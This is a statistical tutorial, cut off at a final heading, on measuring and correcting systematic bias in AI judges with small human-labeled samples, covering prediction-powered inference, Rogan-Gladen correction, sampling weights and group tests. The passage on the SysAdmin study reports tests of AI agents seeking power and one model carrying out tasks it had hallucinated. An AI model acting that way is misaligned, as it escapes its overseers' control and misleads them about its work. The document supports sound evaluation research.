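# Diagnosing systematic AI-judge error from a small human-labeled sample

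## Judge scores, human labels and errors that do not cancel

An AI judge is an AI model that scores or labels the outputs of other AI models, for example as correct, harmful, or better than another response. Human raters can do the same work, but they are slow and expensive. The usual arrangement, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes it, is therefore a large evaluation set with only judge scores and a small calibration set with both judge scores and human labels. The evaluated model is the model whose outputs the judge grades, and the labeled sample is the set of outputs with both kinds of grade.

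Judge scores are compared with human labels, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) treats as the truth, assuming that raters either agree or settle their disagreements by a fixed protocol. The average gap between label and judge score in the labeled sample shows how far off the judge's overall pass rate is. The same labels can also show whether the gap is wider for some outputs than for others, such as those from one evaluated model, long responses, answers to hard questions or outputs in a particular category of harm. This variation is called heterogeneity, and it needs a separate check because a single correction for the whole set removes only the average error.

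### The residual

For any one output, the residual is the human label minus the judge's score. If 1 stands for a pass and 0 for a fail, a residual of −1 means that the judge passed an output that people rejected, and +1 means the reverse. A negative average therefore means that the judge was too generous. Here are eight invented outputs from two evaluated models:

| Output | Evaluated model | Human label | Judge score | Residual |
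|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | A | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 3 | A | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | B | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 8 | B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The judge mislabels two of model A's four outputs, but it wrongly passes one and wrongly fails the other, so its pass rate for A (50%) matches the human one. On model B it makes only one mistake, wrongly passing an output, so its pass rate is 75% instead of 50%. The judge agrees with the human labels more often on B, yet gets B's pass rate wrong. This happens because agreement ignores the direction of mistakes, which determines whether they cancel in the average.

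Random error has a mean residual of zero in every group, and its effect on an average shrinks as the number of items grows. Constant error has the same nonzero mean residual in every group. A judge that scores every model 5 points too high still gets the differences between models right. When the mean residual changes with a feature of the item, such as its length or the model that wrote it, grading more outputs with the same judge does not remove the error, and both the average scores and the differences between groups are wrong. Real judges usually have all three kinds of error.

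### Two standard corrections

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out a general method (PPI for short) for combining many machine predictions with a few trusted measurements. For a mean score it comes down to one addition:

PPI estimate = mean judge score on all items + mean residual on the labeled items

If a judge passes 66% of 10,000 outputs, and the mean residual on a random 200 of them is −6 percentage points, the estimate is 60%. Angelopoulos and colleagues write the correction with the opposite sign, as prediction minus label, and subtract it, which gives the same answer. When the n labeled items and the N judge-only items are separate samples, an approximate 95% interval extends on each side by

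1.96 × √(variance of residuals / n + variance of judge scores / N)

N is usually so large that the interval's width depends almost entirely on the residual term. If the judge's residuals vary little, the interval is narrower than one computed from the human labels alone.

PPI requires nothing of the judge's quality. It does require that the labeled and unlabeled items come from the same distribution, and that nobody fitted the judge to the labels in the sample. Survey statisticians will recognize it: as Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, points out, the formula for a mean is algebraically the difference estimator, which dates from the 1970s. The original version has a weakness, which is that a poor judge can make the interval wider than human labels alone would. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, repaired this with a tuning weight λ:

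PPI++ estimate = mean human label + λ × (mean judge score on the large set − mean judge score on the labeled items)

This estimator is PPI at λ = 1 and does not use the judge's scores at λ = 0. Any fixed λ leaves the estimate unbiased (right on average over repeated samples), so the analyst can choose the value that gives the least noise.

The older Rogan–Gladen estimator comes from epidemiology, where it estimates how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It works with pass/fail verdicts and uses two rates, sensitivity and specificity, instead of the mean residual. Sensitivity is the share of truly good outputs that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of truly bad outputs that it fails. (For a judge that looks for harm, sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs that it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless ones that it clears.) In the table, the judge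 passed three of the four outputs that people accepted, so its sensitivity is 75%, and failed two of the four that people rejected, so its specificity is 50%. Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0.25 here. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses at random.

The formula follows from counting the outputs that the judge passes. Some are good outputs that it rightly accepts and the rest are bad ones that it lets through, so

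judge pass rate = J × true pass rate + (1 − specificity)

and, solving for the true pass rate,

Rogan–Gladen estimate = (judge pass rate + specificity − 1) / J

For the eight outputs, this gives (0.625 + 0.5 − 1) / 0.25 = 0.5, which equals the human pass rate. The two always match when the error rates come from the same outputs whose pass rate is being corrected.

Under the pass-rate equation, a judge with fixed error rates has a mean residual that varies with the model's true pass rate. Lee and colleagues work with a judge of 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. Such a judge passes 60% of the outputs of a model whose true rate is 50%, and 84% of the outputs of a model whose true rate is 90%. It overrates every model whose true rate is below 75% and underrates every model above that. "The judge's error is constant" can therefore mean that its error rates are constant or that its mean residual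 is, and each correction relies on a different one of these assumptions.

The weak point of Rogan–Gladen is its division by J, which magnifies sampling noise in the judge's pass rate fivefold when J is 0.2. If the observed rate falls below the false-positive rate, the estimate turns negative, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) explains. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used an AI model to classify pairs from scientific peer reviews as similar or not, sets such estimates to zero. It estimated sensitivity (0.871) and specificity (0.968) from 164 pairs and states that its correction depends on both holding across 65,704 pairs. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an audit of AI agents that handle transactions, the judge flagged nothing in one batch, so rescaling that zero could not recover the true rate of faults.

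PPI is the better tool for a single population with randomly chosen labels. Chen and colleagues prove that it has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. Rogan–Gladen is worth considering when the labels come from a different population.

### Why the overall average survives

Suppose half of a set of outputs comes from model A and half from model B, and people would accept 60% of each half. The judge passes 62% of A's outputs and 70% of B's, so its mean residual is −2 points for A, −10 for B and −6 overall. PPI correctly lowers the judge's overall pass rate from 66% to 60%, even though the judge's error is five times as large on B as on A.

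This happens because a random labeled sample contains the outputs of A and B, on average, in the same proportions as the full set, so its mean residual gives −2 and −10 the same weights as in the full set. The argument applies to any feature, including unrecorded ones. But it covers only the mean of the population from which the evaluator drew the labels. Evaluators often want a different quantity, and four such cases are common.

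### Four uses in which varying error does harm

Judge scores are most often used to compare models. In the example, adding the pooled correction of −6 points to both models gives scores of 56% and 64%. The raw scores had a false gap of 8 points between two equally good models, and the corrected scores have the same gap because adding a constant to both scores doesn't change the difference between them. Calling the scores "corrected" also gives readers more reason to believe the gap.

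Rogan–Gladen with pooled error rates does worse. Suppose the judge passes 86% of good outputs from either model, but fails 74% of A's bad outputs and only 54% of B's. These rates reproduce the pass rates of 62% for A and 70% for B. Pooled over both models, specificity is 64% and J is 0.5, so the corrected scores are 52% and 68%, which doubles the false gap to 16 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) derives the general rule that when two models share one set of error rates, the corrected gap is the raw gap divided by J, whatever caused the gap. It also reports a real comparison in which a shared correction favored the wrong model with high confidence. Correcting each invented model separately, by either method, returns both scores to 60%.

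This follows from an identity that epidemiologists know from the study of differential misclassification, in which a test errs at different rates in different groups. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, states it for AI evaluation: the error in a measured difference equals the scorer's average signed error in one group minus that in the other. Pooled accuracy is not part of the formula. Crayton asked six models about invented films, cities and scientists and compared their answers under six prompts. On a balanced audit of 288 responses, an automatic scorer reached a high F1 (a common accuracy measure) of 0.916, while its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another. With only 48 responses per prompt, a test could not rule out that the false-positive rates were equal. A larger check on 300 matched cases gives firmer evidence.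 One difference between prompts was 9.3 points according to the scorer and 2.3 according to the reference rater. That rater was another AI model, so the gap measures disagreement between two machines and might have been larger or smaller against human labels.

The same problem affects results reported by subgroup. Suppose A and B are two categories of harm instead of two models, with the same numbers. A pooled correction then understates one category by 4 points and overstates the other by 4, while the total remains right. High accuracy on individual items does not prevent this. *Do We Really Even Need Data?* (2025) shows that estimates of voter turnout by race, which require analysts to predict each voter's race first, were biased even when those predictions were good. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026), which used PPI to correct the errors of an answer-extracting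 program, addressed the problem with a separate correction for each combination of task, model and set-up. Each of these corrections is noisier because it rests on fewer labels.

Labels are expensive, so it is tempting to correct a new model with the labels of an old one. Suppose the evaluator has labels for A only and B arrives later. A's mean residual of −2 turns B's 70% into 68%, and A's error rates in the Rogan–Gladen formula turn it into 73%; the truth is 60%. Fiedler gives the size of the second mistake in large samples:

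bias = (true pass rate × difference in sensitivity − (1 − true pass rate) × difference in specificity) / J

Both differences are the new model's value minus the old model's, and J is the old model's value. In this example, the result is (0 + 0.4 × 0.20) / 0.6, or about 13 points.

Sometimes, however, the evaluator needs borrowed error rates. If a much stronger model, C, has a true rate of 90% and the judge has the same error rates on C's outputs as on A's, the judge passes 80% of them. PPI with A's residual gives 78%, because that residual comes from a model with many more bad outputs, while Rogan–Gladen gives 90%. The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both models, which the evaluator cannot know without some human labels on C. PPI++ needs the same assumption to use one model's labels for another, since Fiedler shows that adjusting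 λ to allow this turns the formula into Rogan–Gladen.

Finally, the mix of items can change after the labels are collected. Lee and colleagues simulated a test set in which half the answers were correct and varied the share of correct answers in the labeled set from 25% to 75%. PPI was biased whenever the two shares differed, but Rogan–Gladen was not. The simulation held the judge's error rates fixed by design, and a change in the kind of item can break that condition. If a judge has a mean residual of zero on short responses and −10 points on long ones, labels from an even mix give a correction of −5. If three quarters of next month's responses are long, the right correction is −7.5, and the old one leaves that month's average 2.5 points too high. Rogan–Gladen also fails if the judge passes more bad answers when they are long, because the judge's overall specificity then falls as long answers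 become more common. Lee and colleagues name response length as one influence on error rates and discuss a weaker assumption, that the rates stay fixed only among responses of similar length.

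## The labeled sample: which items to draw and how far to trust the labels

An evaluator who can pay for 200 human labels has to choose which 200 outputs to label. In a simple random sample, every output has the same chance of selection, and the sample's mean residual estimates that of the whole set without any weighting. But a simple random sample contains few outputs from rare categories. If 3% of the outputs belong to one category of harm, a random 200 will contain about six of them, too few to learn much about how the judge errs in that category. Evaluators therefore often sample some kinds of output more heavily than others. They can still estimate the mean residual of the whole set if they know how much more heavily they sampled each kind and weight the residuals to correct for it.

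### Inclusion probabilities and weights

An output's inclusion probability is the chance that the sampling procedure selects it for labeling. Its weight is one divided by this probability, which is the number of outputs in the full set that it represents.

Suppose a judge flags 500 of 10,000 outputs as harmful. Human raters label a random 100 of the flagged outputs and find 80 harmful, then label a random 100 of the 9,500 unflagged ones and find 2 harmful. The raters labeled 1 in 5 flagged outputs and 1 in 95 unflagged ones, so each labeled output has a weight of 5 or 95, respectively. The 80 harmful flagged outputs represent an estimated 400, and the 2 harmful unflagged ones represent an estimated 190. The judge caught 80 of the 82 harmful outputs in the raw sample, or 98%, but an estimated 400 of 590 in the full set, or 68%.

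| Quantity | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 98% | 68% |
| Specificity | 83% | 99% |
| Share of outputs that are harmful | 41% | 5.9% |
| Mean residual (1 = harmless, 0 = harmful) | +9 points | −0.9 points |

Without weights, even the sign in the last row is wrong, making the judge look much too strict when it is slightly too generous. The share of flags that are correct is 80% with or without weights, because the raters drew all flagged outputs at the same rate. More generally, an evaluator who samples by some feature needs weights only for figures that combine levels of that feature.

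Weighting removes the bias, but the 68% estimate is still noisy because it depends on two outputs, each of which stands for 95. A 95% interval for 2 in 100 runs from 0.2% to 7%, so the unflagged group might contain anywhere from 23 to 669 harmful outputs, and the judge's sensitivity might be anywhere from 37% to 95%. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), which deals with AI labels used as variables in regressions, explains that false alarms are easy to measure because the flagged group is small, while missed cases are harder because they are scattered through a large unflagged group. It advises auditors to sample both groups in every cell of the comparison and to concentrate the unflagged sample where missed cases are likely.

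In a stratified sample, the evaluator fixes the expected number of labels for each group in advance, for example 50 for each of four models. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) did this by document length. It concerns software that removes signs of race from documents before charging decisions. An AI critic had checked 4,879 documents for signs the software had missed. The researchers drew documents of under 250 words with probability 0.0384 and longer ones with probability 0.00715, which gives weights of about 26 and 140. Short documents made up 78 of the 103 sampled (76%) but 43% of the full set. The estimates used the known probabilities to correct for this imbalance.

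The same weights fit into a correction like PPI. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) uses a standard estimator of this kind:

estimate = average over all outputs of [predicted label + (human label − predicted label) / inclusion probability]

The second term applies only to outputs with a human label. If the prediction is the judge's score and every output has the same inclusion probability, the formula is the same as PPI's. As with PPI, poor predictions do not bias the estimate if the evaluator fixes the probabilities before drawing the sample and none is zero. An evaluator who labels only flagged outputs gives all the others a probability of zero, and no weighting can then recover what the judge missed among them.

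### Audits that oversampled flags and disagreements

*Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (Liu, Wu and Fang, 2026) shows how much the choice of sample can change a judge's measured agreement with human labels. Text-to-SQL systems turn a question into a database query, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, decided whether each query was faithful to its question. After analysts complained about the judge's rejections, two of the researchers labeled 234 queries, most of which it had flagged, and another 200 drawn uniformly at random. The same judge's agreement with the human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.04 on the first set and 0.42 on the second.

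The 234 queries were still useful for studying the judge's errors. The judge had wrongly flagged 148 of the 192 faithful ones, and the researchers traced about two thirds of these false flags to its objecting to unusual but legitimate grade codes in the results. A random sample of the same size would have contained far fewer false flags. But the set could not give a rate for the whole pipeline, so the researchers used the random 200 for that. A replacement judge had called 84.3% of the 1,482 accepted queries faithful, and reweighting by its accuracy on the random sample raised the estimate to about 90.6%.

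A sample built from one judge's flags also makes comparisons between that judge and others unfair. The replacement's kappa was higher than the old judge's by 0.68 on the 234 queries and by 0.52 on the random 200. The replacement did better on both samples, but if two judges were closer, the choice of sample could determine which one scored higher.

Crayton also found that results depended on the sample. The scorer's F1 was 0.669 in an audit of 550 responses that deliberately included many hard cases, and 0.916 in the balanced audit. Under the neutral prompt, 67% of the scorer's positive labels were correct among the hard cases and 96% in the balanced sample. Applying the hard-case figures to the whole study requires weights, which can only be computed from a record of how the cases were chosen.

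*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026), a test of whether AI agents seek power while they administer a computer system, calculated its judge's accuracy partly by assuming that unreviewed, unflagged runs were harmless. The study ran seven models on 2,800 tasks, and the judge flagged 51 of the runs. Two annotators reviewed all 51, plus a random 51 of the 2,749 unflagged runs. They confirmed 40 of the flags and found no power-seeking in the unflagged runs they reviewed. After checking more unflagged runs and again finding none, they counted all 2,749 as harmless, which gave a specificity of 0.996 and a sensitivity of exactly 1.

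Weighting the 102 reviewed runs by their inclusion probabilities (1 for flagged runs, about 0.019 for the others) gives the same two numbers, so the point estimates are reasonable, but the sensitivity estimate is very uncertain. The 51 random runs contained no cases, yet the true rate among unflagged runs could still be as high as 5.7% at 95% confidence. At that rate, there would be about 157 missed runs and 40 confirmed ones, so sensitivity would be only 20%. The additional reviews lower this upper bound, but it would take about 200 clean runs in total to bring it down to 40 missed cases. The paper's formula for the confidence interval adds no uncertainty when sensitivity is assumed to be exactly 1, and Azarm and colleagues list this assumption among their limitations.

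They also pool their error rates over the seven models, although they report that Gemini 2.5 Pro was flagged for carrying out tasks it had hallucinated. Since the annotators reviewed every flag, they could have counted the confirmed flags for each model without assuming that false flags were equally common for all seven.

Evaluators who have two judges can oversample the items on which they disagree. In *Damage Predicts Recovery* (Ye, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a study of compressed language models on financial tasks, DeepSeek and Claude marked the same 3,000 responses and disagreed on 252. One of the researchers labeled all 252 disagreements and 252 of the 2,748 agreements, without seeing either judge's verdict. Each labeled agreement therefore has a weight of about 11, and each disagreement a weight of 1. After weighting, DeepSeek matched the human label on 91.4% of responses and Claude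 on 90.0%. Without weights, the same labels would have given roughly 76% and 68%.

Where the judges disagreed, the human sided with DeepSeek about three times in five, so disagreements account for only about 3.5 of DeepSeek's 8.6 points of error. The other 5 points or so, about 60% of its errors, come from responses on which Claude made the same mistake. Labeling only the disagreements would have shown which judge was better but missed most of its errors.

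### The same prompts for every model

To test whether the judge treats models differently, the evaluator can draw prompts instead of outputs and label every model's response to each prompt. If model A's labeled outputs happen to answer harder prompts than model B's, a difference between their mean residuals may reflect only prompt difficulty. Using the same prompts for every model rules out this explanation and usually gives the comparison more statistical power. Crayton's check on matched cases used this design, with four follow-up prompts in place of models.

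Labeling every model's response to the same prompts reduces coverage. With four models, 200 labels cover only 50 prompts, which may leave some categories almost empty. Responses to the same prompt also tend to share its difficulties, so they are not independent observations. A bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by redrawing the sample many times, should therefore redraw whole prompts with all their responses. If model A's responses are longer than model B's, the judge's error may differ between them because of length or because of the model, and matching prompts cannot separate the two.

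### The limits of targeted labeling

Since labels are scarce, it seems sensible to use more of them where the judge is likely to be wrong. Jerzy Neyman's rule from survey theory, designed for estimating an overall mean, gives each group labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its residuals. In the example of the 500 flagged outputs, the standard deviation is 0.40 among flagged outputs and 0.14 among unflagged ones, so the rule assigns 26 labels to the flagged group and 174 to the other. This sample estimates the overall mean residual as precisely as a simple random sample of about 247. The even split of 100 and 100 is only as precise as a random sample of about 160, but it is better for estimating how often a flag is correct, since a random sample of 200 would contain only about ten flagged outputs.

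The rule requires the evaluator to know in advance where the residuals vary most. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested whether the judge's own scores can show where. GPT-5 scored several candidate responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The task was to estimate how much better its highest-scored responses were than randomly picked ones, using reference scores for only some of the prompts. One plan favored prompts on which the judge's top two scores were close, on the theory that close scores indicate doubt. The estimate's variance was 1.2 times as large as under random sampling when a quarter of the prompts were labeled, and twice as large when half were. An ideal plan cut the variance by 45% and 77%, respectively, but it used the reference scores themselves, which no evaluator has in advance.

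Targeting failed because the judge's scores gave little sign of where the errors were. The best available feature, the spread of the judge's scores across a prompt's candidates, had a correlation of 0.16 with the squared residuals, explaining about 2.5% of their variation. (These residuals are what remains after a fitted prediction, not the difference between label and score.) Landesberg calculates that a 20% cut in variance would need a correlation of at least 0.58, and recommends random sampling. The result comes from one main dataset, measured against stored reference scores, and a judge that used only about 20 distinct values. In a subset of 500 prompts, the judge's top two scores were tied 99% of the time, so the gap between them carried almost no information. Targeting might work better with a judge that gives finer scores, but an evaluator should check that on a pilot sample first.

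A pilot can also set the inclusion probabilities for a second round of labeling. According to *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, the combined estimate stays unbiased if the evaluator assigns outputs to the two rounds before drawing any labels, fixes the second round's probabilities before drawing from it, and does not use the second round's labels in the predictions for the pilot. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) adapts the selection as labels arrive. Its intervals remained valid when the judges were biased, when their errors were strongly correlated, and when all of them failed together on about 8% of the items. Validity came from the random selection, and the judges' quality affected only how many labels the method needed.

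### Separate labels for fitting and testing

A calibration function, fitted on labeled items, predicts a human label from a judge score. An evaluator will then want to know whether any group's mean residual still differs from zero, but can't find out from the labels used in the fit. Ordinary least squares with an intercept makes the mean residual of the fitted items exactly zero. With a separate intercept for each model, it makes every model's mean residual on those items zero, however badly the function would do on new outputs.

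A function without such terms also predicts the labels it was fitted to better than new ones. Suppose that for each judge score, it predicts the average of five human labels for outputs with that score. Each label then makes up a fifth of its own prediction. If the labels have variance V around their true average, the residuals of the five have variance 0.8V, while the residual of a new output has variance 1.2V. A test on the fitting labels would understate the variance of the errors by a third.

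The simplest remedy is to set some labels aside for testing, but when labels are few, cross-fitting wastes less. The evaluator divides the labeled items into, say, five parts, fits the function on four, computes residuals on the fifth, and repeats this until every part has been held out, so that each item's prediction comes from a function fitted without it. All responses to one prompt should go into the same part, because otherwise the function can fit a prompt's peculiarities from one response and use them to predict another.

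Rewriting a judge's instructions until its verdicts match the labels also fits the judge to those labels, so they should no longer be used to test it. Liu and colleagues chose not to fine-tune any judge on their 234 labeled queries, because the same annotators would then have supplied both the training and the test labels. Cross-fitting does not solve that problem, since it separates the items but not the annotators.

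### Human labels as a yardstick

So far we have treated the human labels as the truth. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that when raters make mistakes, the judge's estimated sensitivity and false-positive rate measure its agreement with the raters instead of its accuracy. When the outcome is rare, even careful raters can make a good judge look bad. Suppose 5% of outputs are harmful, the judge is perfect, and raters catch every harmful output but also mark 2% of harmless ones as harmful. The raters then call 6.9% of outputs harmful while the judge flags only 5%, so its apparent sensitivity is 72%. In the earlier example, the estimate of 190 missed outputs came from two labels among 100 unflagged outputs. Raters with this error rate would produce about two such labels even if the judge had missed nothing. Labels with large weights therefore deserve a second,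 independent rating first.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* shows how to recover the judge's true error rates when the raters' error rates are known, provided that the raters' and judge's errors are independent given the true label. This assumption is hard to defend when the same kind of item misleads both, such as a fluent answer with a subtle mistake. The residual is then zero although both are wrong, and more labels of the same kind will not reveal the error.

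Random mistakes in pass/fail labels can also make a judge appear to favor a stronger model. If raters mislabel 5% of passing outputs and 5% of failing ones, a model with a true pass rate of 90% gets a human pass rate of 86%, while a model at 50% stays at 50%. Against these labels, a perfect judge has a mean residual of −4 points on the strong model and zero on the weak one. With three independent raters and a majority vote, the label error falls to 0.7% and the false residual on the strong model to −0.6 points.

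That argues for several raters per item, but precision argues for more items. For n items with k ratings each, the variance of the mean residual is

(variance between items + variance between ratings of the same item / k) / n

If both variances are 0.10 and the budget is 300 ratings, one rating on each of 300 items gives a standard error of 2.6 points, and three ratings on each of 100 items give 3.7. Single ratings always give the smaller standard error if a rating costs the same on a new item as on an old one. A reasonable compromise is to rate most items once and a random subset two or three times, because the repeated ratings show how large the raters' own errors are.

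### When raters disagree for good reasons

A second rating can't settle every disagreement, because some items have more than one defensible rating. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, separate three causes of variation in human ratings. Raters may interpret the item differently, lapse in attention, or find two answers reasonable and have to pick one. Only the lapses are mistakes. The third cause arises because the rating form requires a single answer, and it can look like judge error because people and AI models may choose differently between reasonable answers.

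Suppose raters and the judge agree on every clear item. On ambiguous items, where both would accept either label, raters choose "pass" 70% of the time and the judge 30%. The mean residual is then +4 points in a category where 10% of items are ambiguous and +16 in one where 40% are. The judge seems harsher in the second category, even though it agrees with the raters about which labels are acceptable for every item.

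Guerdan and colleagues compared ways of validating a judge on a dataset of online comments rated for toxicity, with five commercial models as candidates. The usual method, which picks the judge that agrees most with a single aggregated label per item, chose a judge that performed 34% worse than the one chosen when the researchers allowed for ambiguity. They propose letting raters mark every answer they consider reasonable. Adding an option such as "maybe", for items on which both answers are defensible, captures the same information. Disagreement between the judge and the raters on ambiguous items can still be a real error. If the published result is the share of outputs that people pass when they must choose, a judge that breaks ties differently gets that share wrong. The evaluator can use the ambiguity ratings to decide whether to change the judge or the question.

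Human raters have biases too, and a human bias affects the residual in the same way as the opposite bias in the judge. If raters give long responses 5 points more than they deserve and the judge does not, the mean residual on long responses is +5, and the judge looks too harsh on them. An evaluator cannot tell from the residuals alone whether the raters or the judge are biased. To find out, the evaluator can compare both with answers that can be checked independently, such as solutions to mathematics problems, or ask specialists to rate a subset again.

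Part of the danger can be avoided when collecting the labels. Raters should not see the judge's verdict or the name of the evaluated model, and each should rate outputs from every group. If one rater labels all of A's outputs and a stricter rater labels all of B's, the difference between the raters will look like a difference in how the judge treats A and B.

### How noisy labels create false favoritism

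A common test for favoritism checks whether the judge gives one group higher scores than another at the same human score. The evaluator regresses the judge's score on the human score and a group indicator, then interprets the indicator's coefficient as favoritism. When the human scores are noisy, this test shows favoritism even if the judge is unbiased.

Suppose the judge's score and the human score each equal the true quality of the output plus independent noise that averages zero. Group A is better than group B by some gap in average quality. The reliability of the human scores is the share of their variance within a group that comes from true quality, with noise making up the rest. For an output with human score h, the best linear prediction of its true quality is

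group average + reliability × (h − group average)

The unbiased judge's score follows this prediction on average. Comparing the two groups at the same h leaves

apparent favoritism = (1 − reliability) × quality gap

With a reliability of 0.6 and a gap of 0.5, the coefficient is 0.2. Suppose the average quality is 0.5 in A and 0 in B, and consider outputs with a human score of 0.5. That score is average for A, so the expected quality of A's outputs with that score is 0.5. For B the score is high and was probably inflated by rating error, so the expected quality is 0.3. The judge therefore appears to favor A by 0.2, even though it scores both sets of outputs correctly.

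Collecting more ratings per item reduces the false coefficient, while adding items only makes it more significant. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.6, the average of three has a reliability of 0.82, and the false coefficient falls from 0.2 to about 0.09. The evaluator can also estimate the reliability from items with two ratings and subtract the expected false coefficient from the measured one. This matters for studies of self-preference, a judge's tendency to score its own outputs higher than equally good outputs of others. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) notes that measured self-preference can partly reflect real differences in quality.

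The plain mean residual avoids the problem under the same conditions. In both groups, the human scores and the judge's scores each average to the true quality, so their difference averages zero regardless of reliability.

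## How to test whether judge error differs between groups

A judge's error can differ between two groups of outputs in three ways. The mean residual can differ, which means the judge is more generous to one group. The error rates can differ, which means outputs with the same human label have different chances of passing depending on their group. The reliability of the verdicts can also differ, which means a pass is more likely to be right in one group. This third difference is a difference in calibration, because one calibration function cannot fit both groups. An evaluator should decide which difference matters before picking a test, since the same data can lead to different conclusions about each.

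### Equal error rates, unequal residuals

Suppose a judge has 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity on each of two models' outputs. People would accept 80% of the strong model's outputs and 40% of the weak model's.

| Quantity | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 80% | 40% |
| Judge's pass rate | 76% | 48% |
| Mean residual | +4 points | −8 points |
| Share of the judge's passes that are right | 95% | 75% |
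| Share of the judge's fails that are right | 67% | 92% |

A judge can underrate a strong model and overrate a weak one even if its error rates on good outputs and on bad outputs are the same for both models, as in the earlier example from Lee and colleagues. Most of the strong model's outputs are good, so the judge has more chances to fail a good output than to pass a bad one. A gap between models in mean residuals, or in how often a pass is correct, therefore does not prove favoritism.

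A judge can have the same mean residual on two groups and still make more errors on one of them. Suppose two models both have a true pass rate of 50%, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 90% on the first model and both 60% on the second. The mean residual is zero for each model, but the judge mislabels 10% of the first model's outputs and 40% of the second's.

In a well-known dispute about COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, the two sides measured error differently. Critics found that among people who did not reoffend, the software labeled Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. The developer replied that a high-risk label was at least as reliable for Black defendants. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, confirmed the developer's claim, finding with 90% confidence that the label was right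 more often for Black defendants by at least 1.87 percentage points. Both claims can be true because the first is about defendants who did not reoffend and the second is about defendants labeled high-risk.

The mean residual is the right comparison for evaluators who publish average scores, because it equals the error in the average. Error rates are suited to testing whether the judge favors one group. Two models' error rates also need to match before evaluators use one model's rates to correct the other's scores with the Rogan–Gladen correction. Of the three comparisons, error rates are the most vulnerable to mistakes in the human labels, which can make the judge appear to favor a group when it doesn't. Calibration matters to evaluators who act on single verdicts, for example by discarding every output that the judge fails, or who apply one calibration function to several models.

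In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) measured how much the mix of good and bad outputs affects calibration. They had GPT-4o-mini judge pairs of chatbot responses in which response A was the true winner about 51% of the time. A calibration function's estimates were 14 points too low when it was fitted on labels in which A won 30% of the time, and 14 points too high when A won 70%. Rogan–Gladen estimates stayed within 0.7 points on average. When the mixes matched, however, calibration had a typical error of 0.9 points, compared with 3.2 for Rogan–Gladen.

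### Testing one group

The mean residual test asks whether the judge is right on average within a single group. The evaluator computes the residual of each labeled output in the group, then their mean and variance, and divides the mean by its standard error:

z = mean residual / √(variance of residuals / n)

A z beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. The test assumes that the n labeled outputs are a random draw from the group, that their residuals are independent, and that nobody fitted the judge or a calibration function to these labels. It also assumes that the mean residual is roughly normally distributed, which is doubtful when the group contains only a few judge errors.

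Landesberg and Narayan applied this test to calibrated scores. They fitted a calibration function on one model's responses and tested its residuals on four other configurations. Three passed, and a deliberately unhelpful one failed. However, they used GPT-5's scores as the reference instead of human labels. They recommend 50 to 200 labels for each model tested.

When the scores come from a fitted function, the mean residual can be nonzero because the new model differs from the old one or because the function was fitted to too few labels to be accurate. Error in the function tends to shift all groups' residuals in the same direction, so it affects a comparison between groups less than it affects a test of whether one group's mean residual is zero. The ordinary standard error does not fully account for this error in either test, because it treats the function as known.

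The mean error can also be zero because positive and negative errors cancel. Landesberg and Narayan suggest repeating the test within tenths of the score range, but with 50 labels each tenth would hold about five, which is too few. Two or three bands are more realistic.

### Testing two groups

For two groups with separately drawn prompts, the test statistic is

z = (mean residual of A − mean residual of B) / √(variance in A / n in A + variance in B / n in B)

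The test should be on the difference between the groups' mean residuals, because separate one-group tests can give different results even when the groups' residuals are similar. Suppose A and B have mean residuals of −13 and −11 points, with 50 labels each and a residual variance of 0.2. A's residual is significant (p = 0.04) and B's is not (p = 0.08), but the difference between them is only 2 points with a standard error of 9, which is no evidence that the judge treats A and B differently.

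If both models answered the same prompts, the evaluator subtracts B's residual from A's for each prompt and tests whether the average difference is zero. This average is also the error in the judge's comparison of the two models.

Crayton used this design to test separately whether an effect exists and whether the scorer measures it correctly. Insisting to the model that an invented film or city existed, rather than neutrally asking it to reconsider, raised the rate of unsupported claims by 11.3 points according to the automatic scorer and 7.0 according to the reference rater. The rater's 95% interval excluded zero, so the effect was probably real. The interval for the scorer's overstatement, 0.3 to 8.5 points, also excluded zero. In another comparison, the effect was −16.3 points according to the scorer and −16.7 according to the rater, and the interval for the discrepancy, −3.3 to 4.0,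 included zero.

This test is still needed when the judge has a high agreement score. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated judges with various biases and used their raw scores to test for differences between equally good systems. In one pass/fail scenario with strong bias, the tests gave false positives about 37% of the time instead of the intended 5%, even though the judge had a kappa of 0.81.

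### Testing several groups at once

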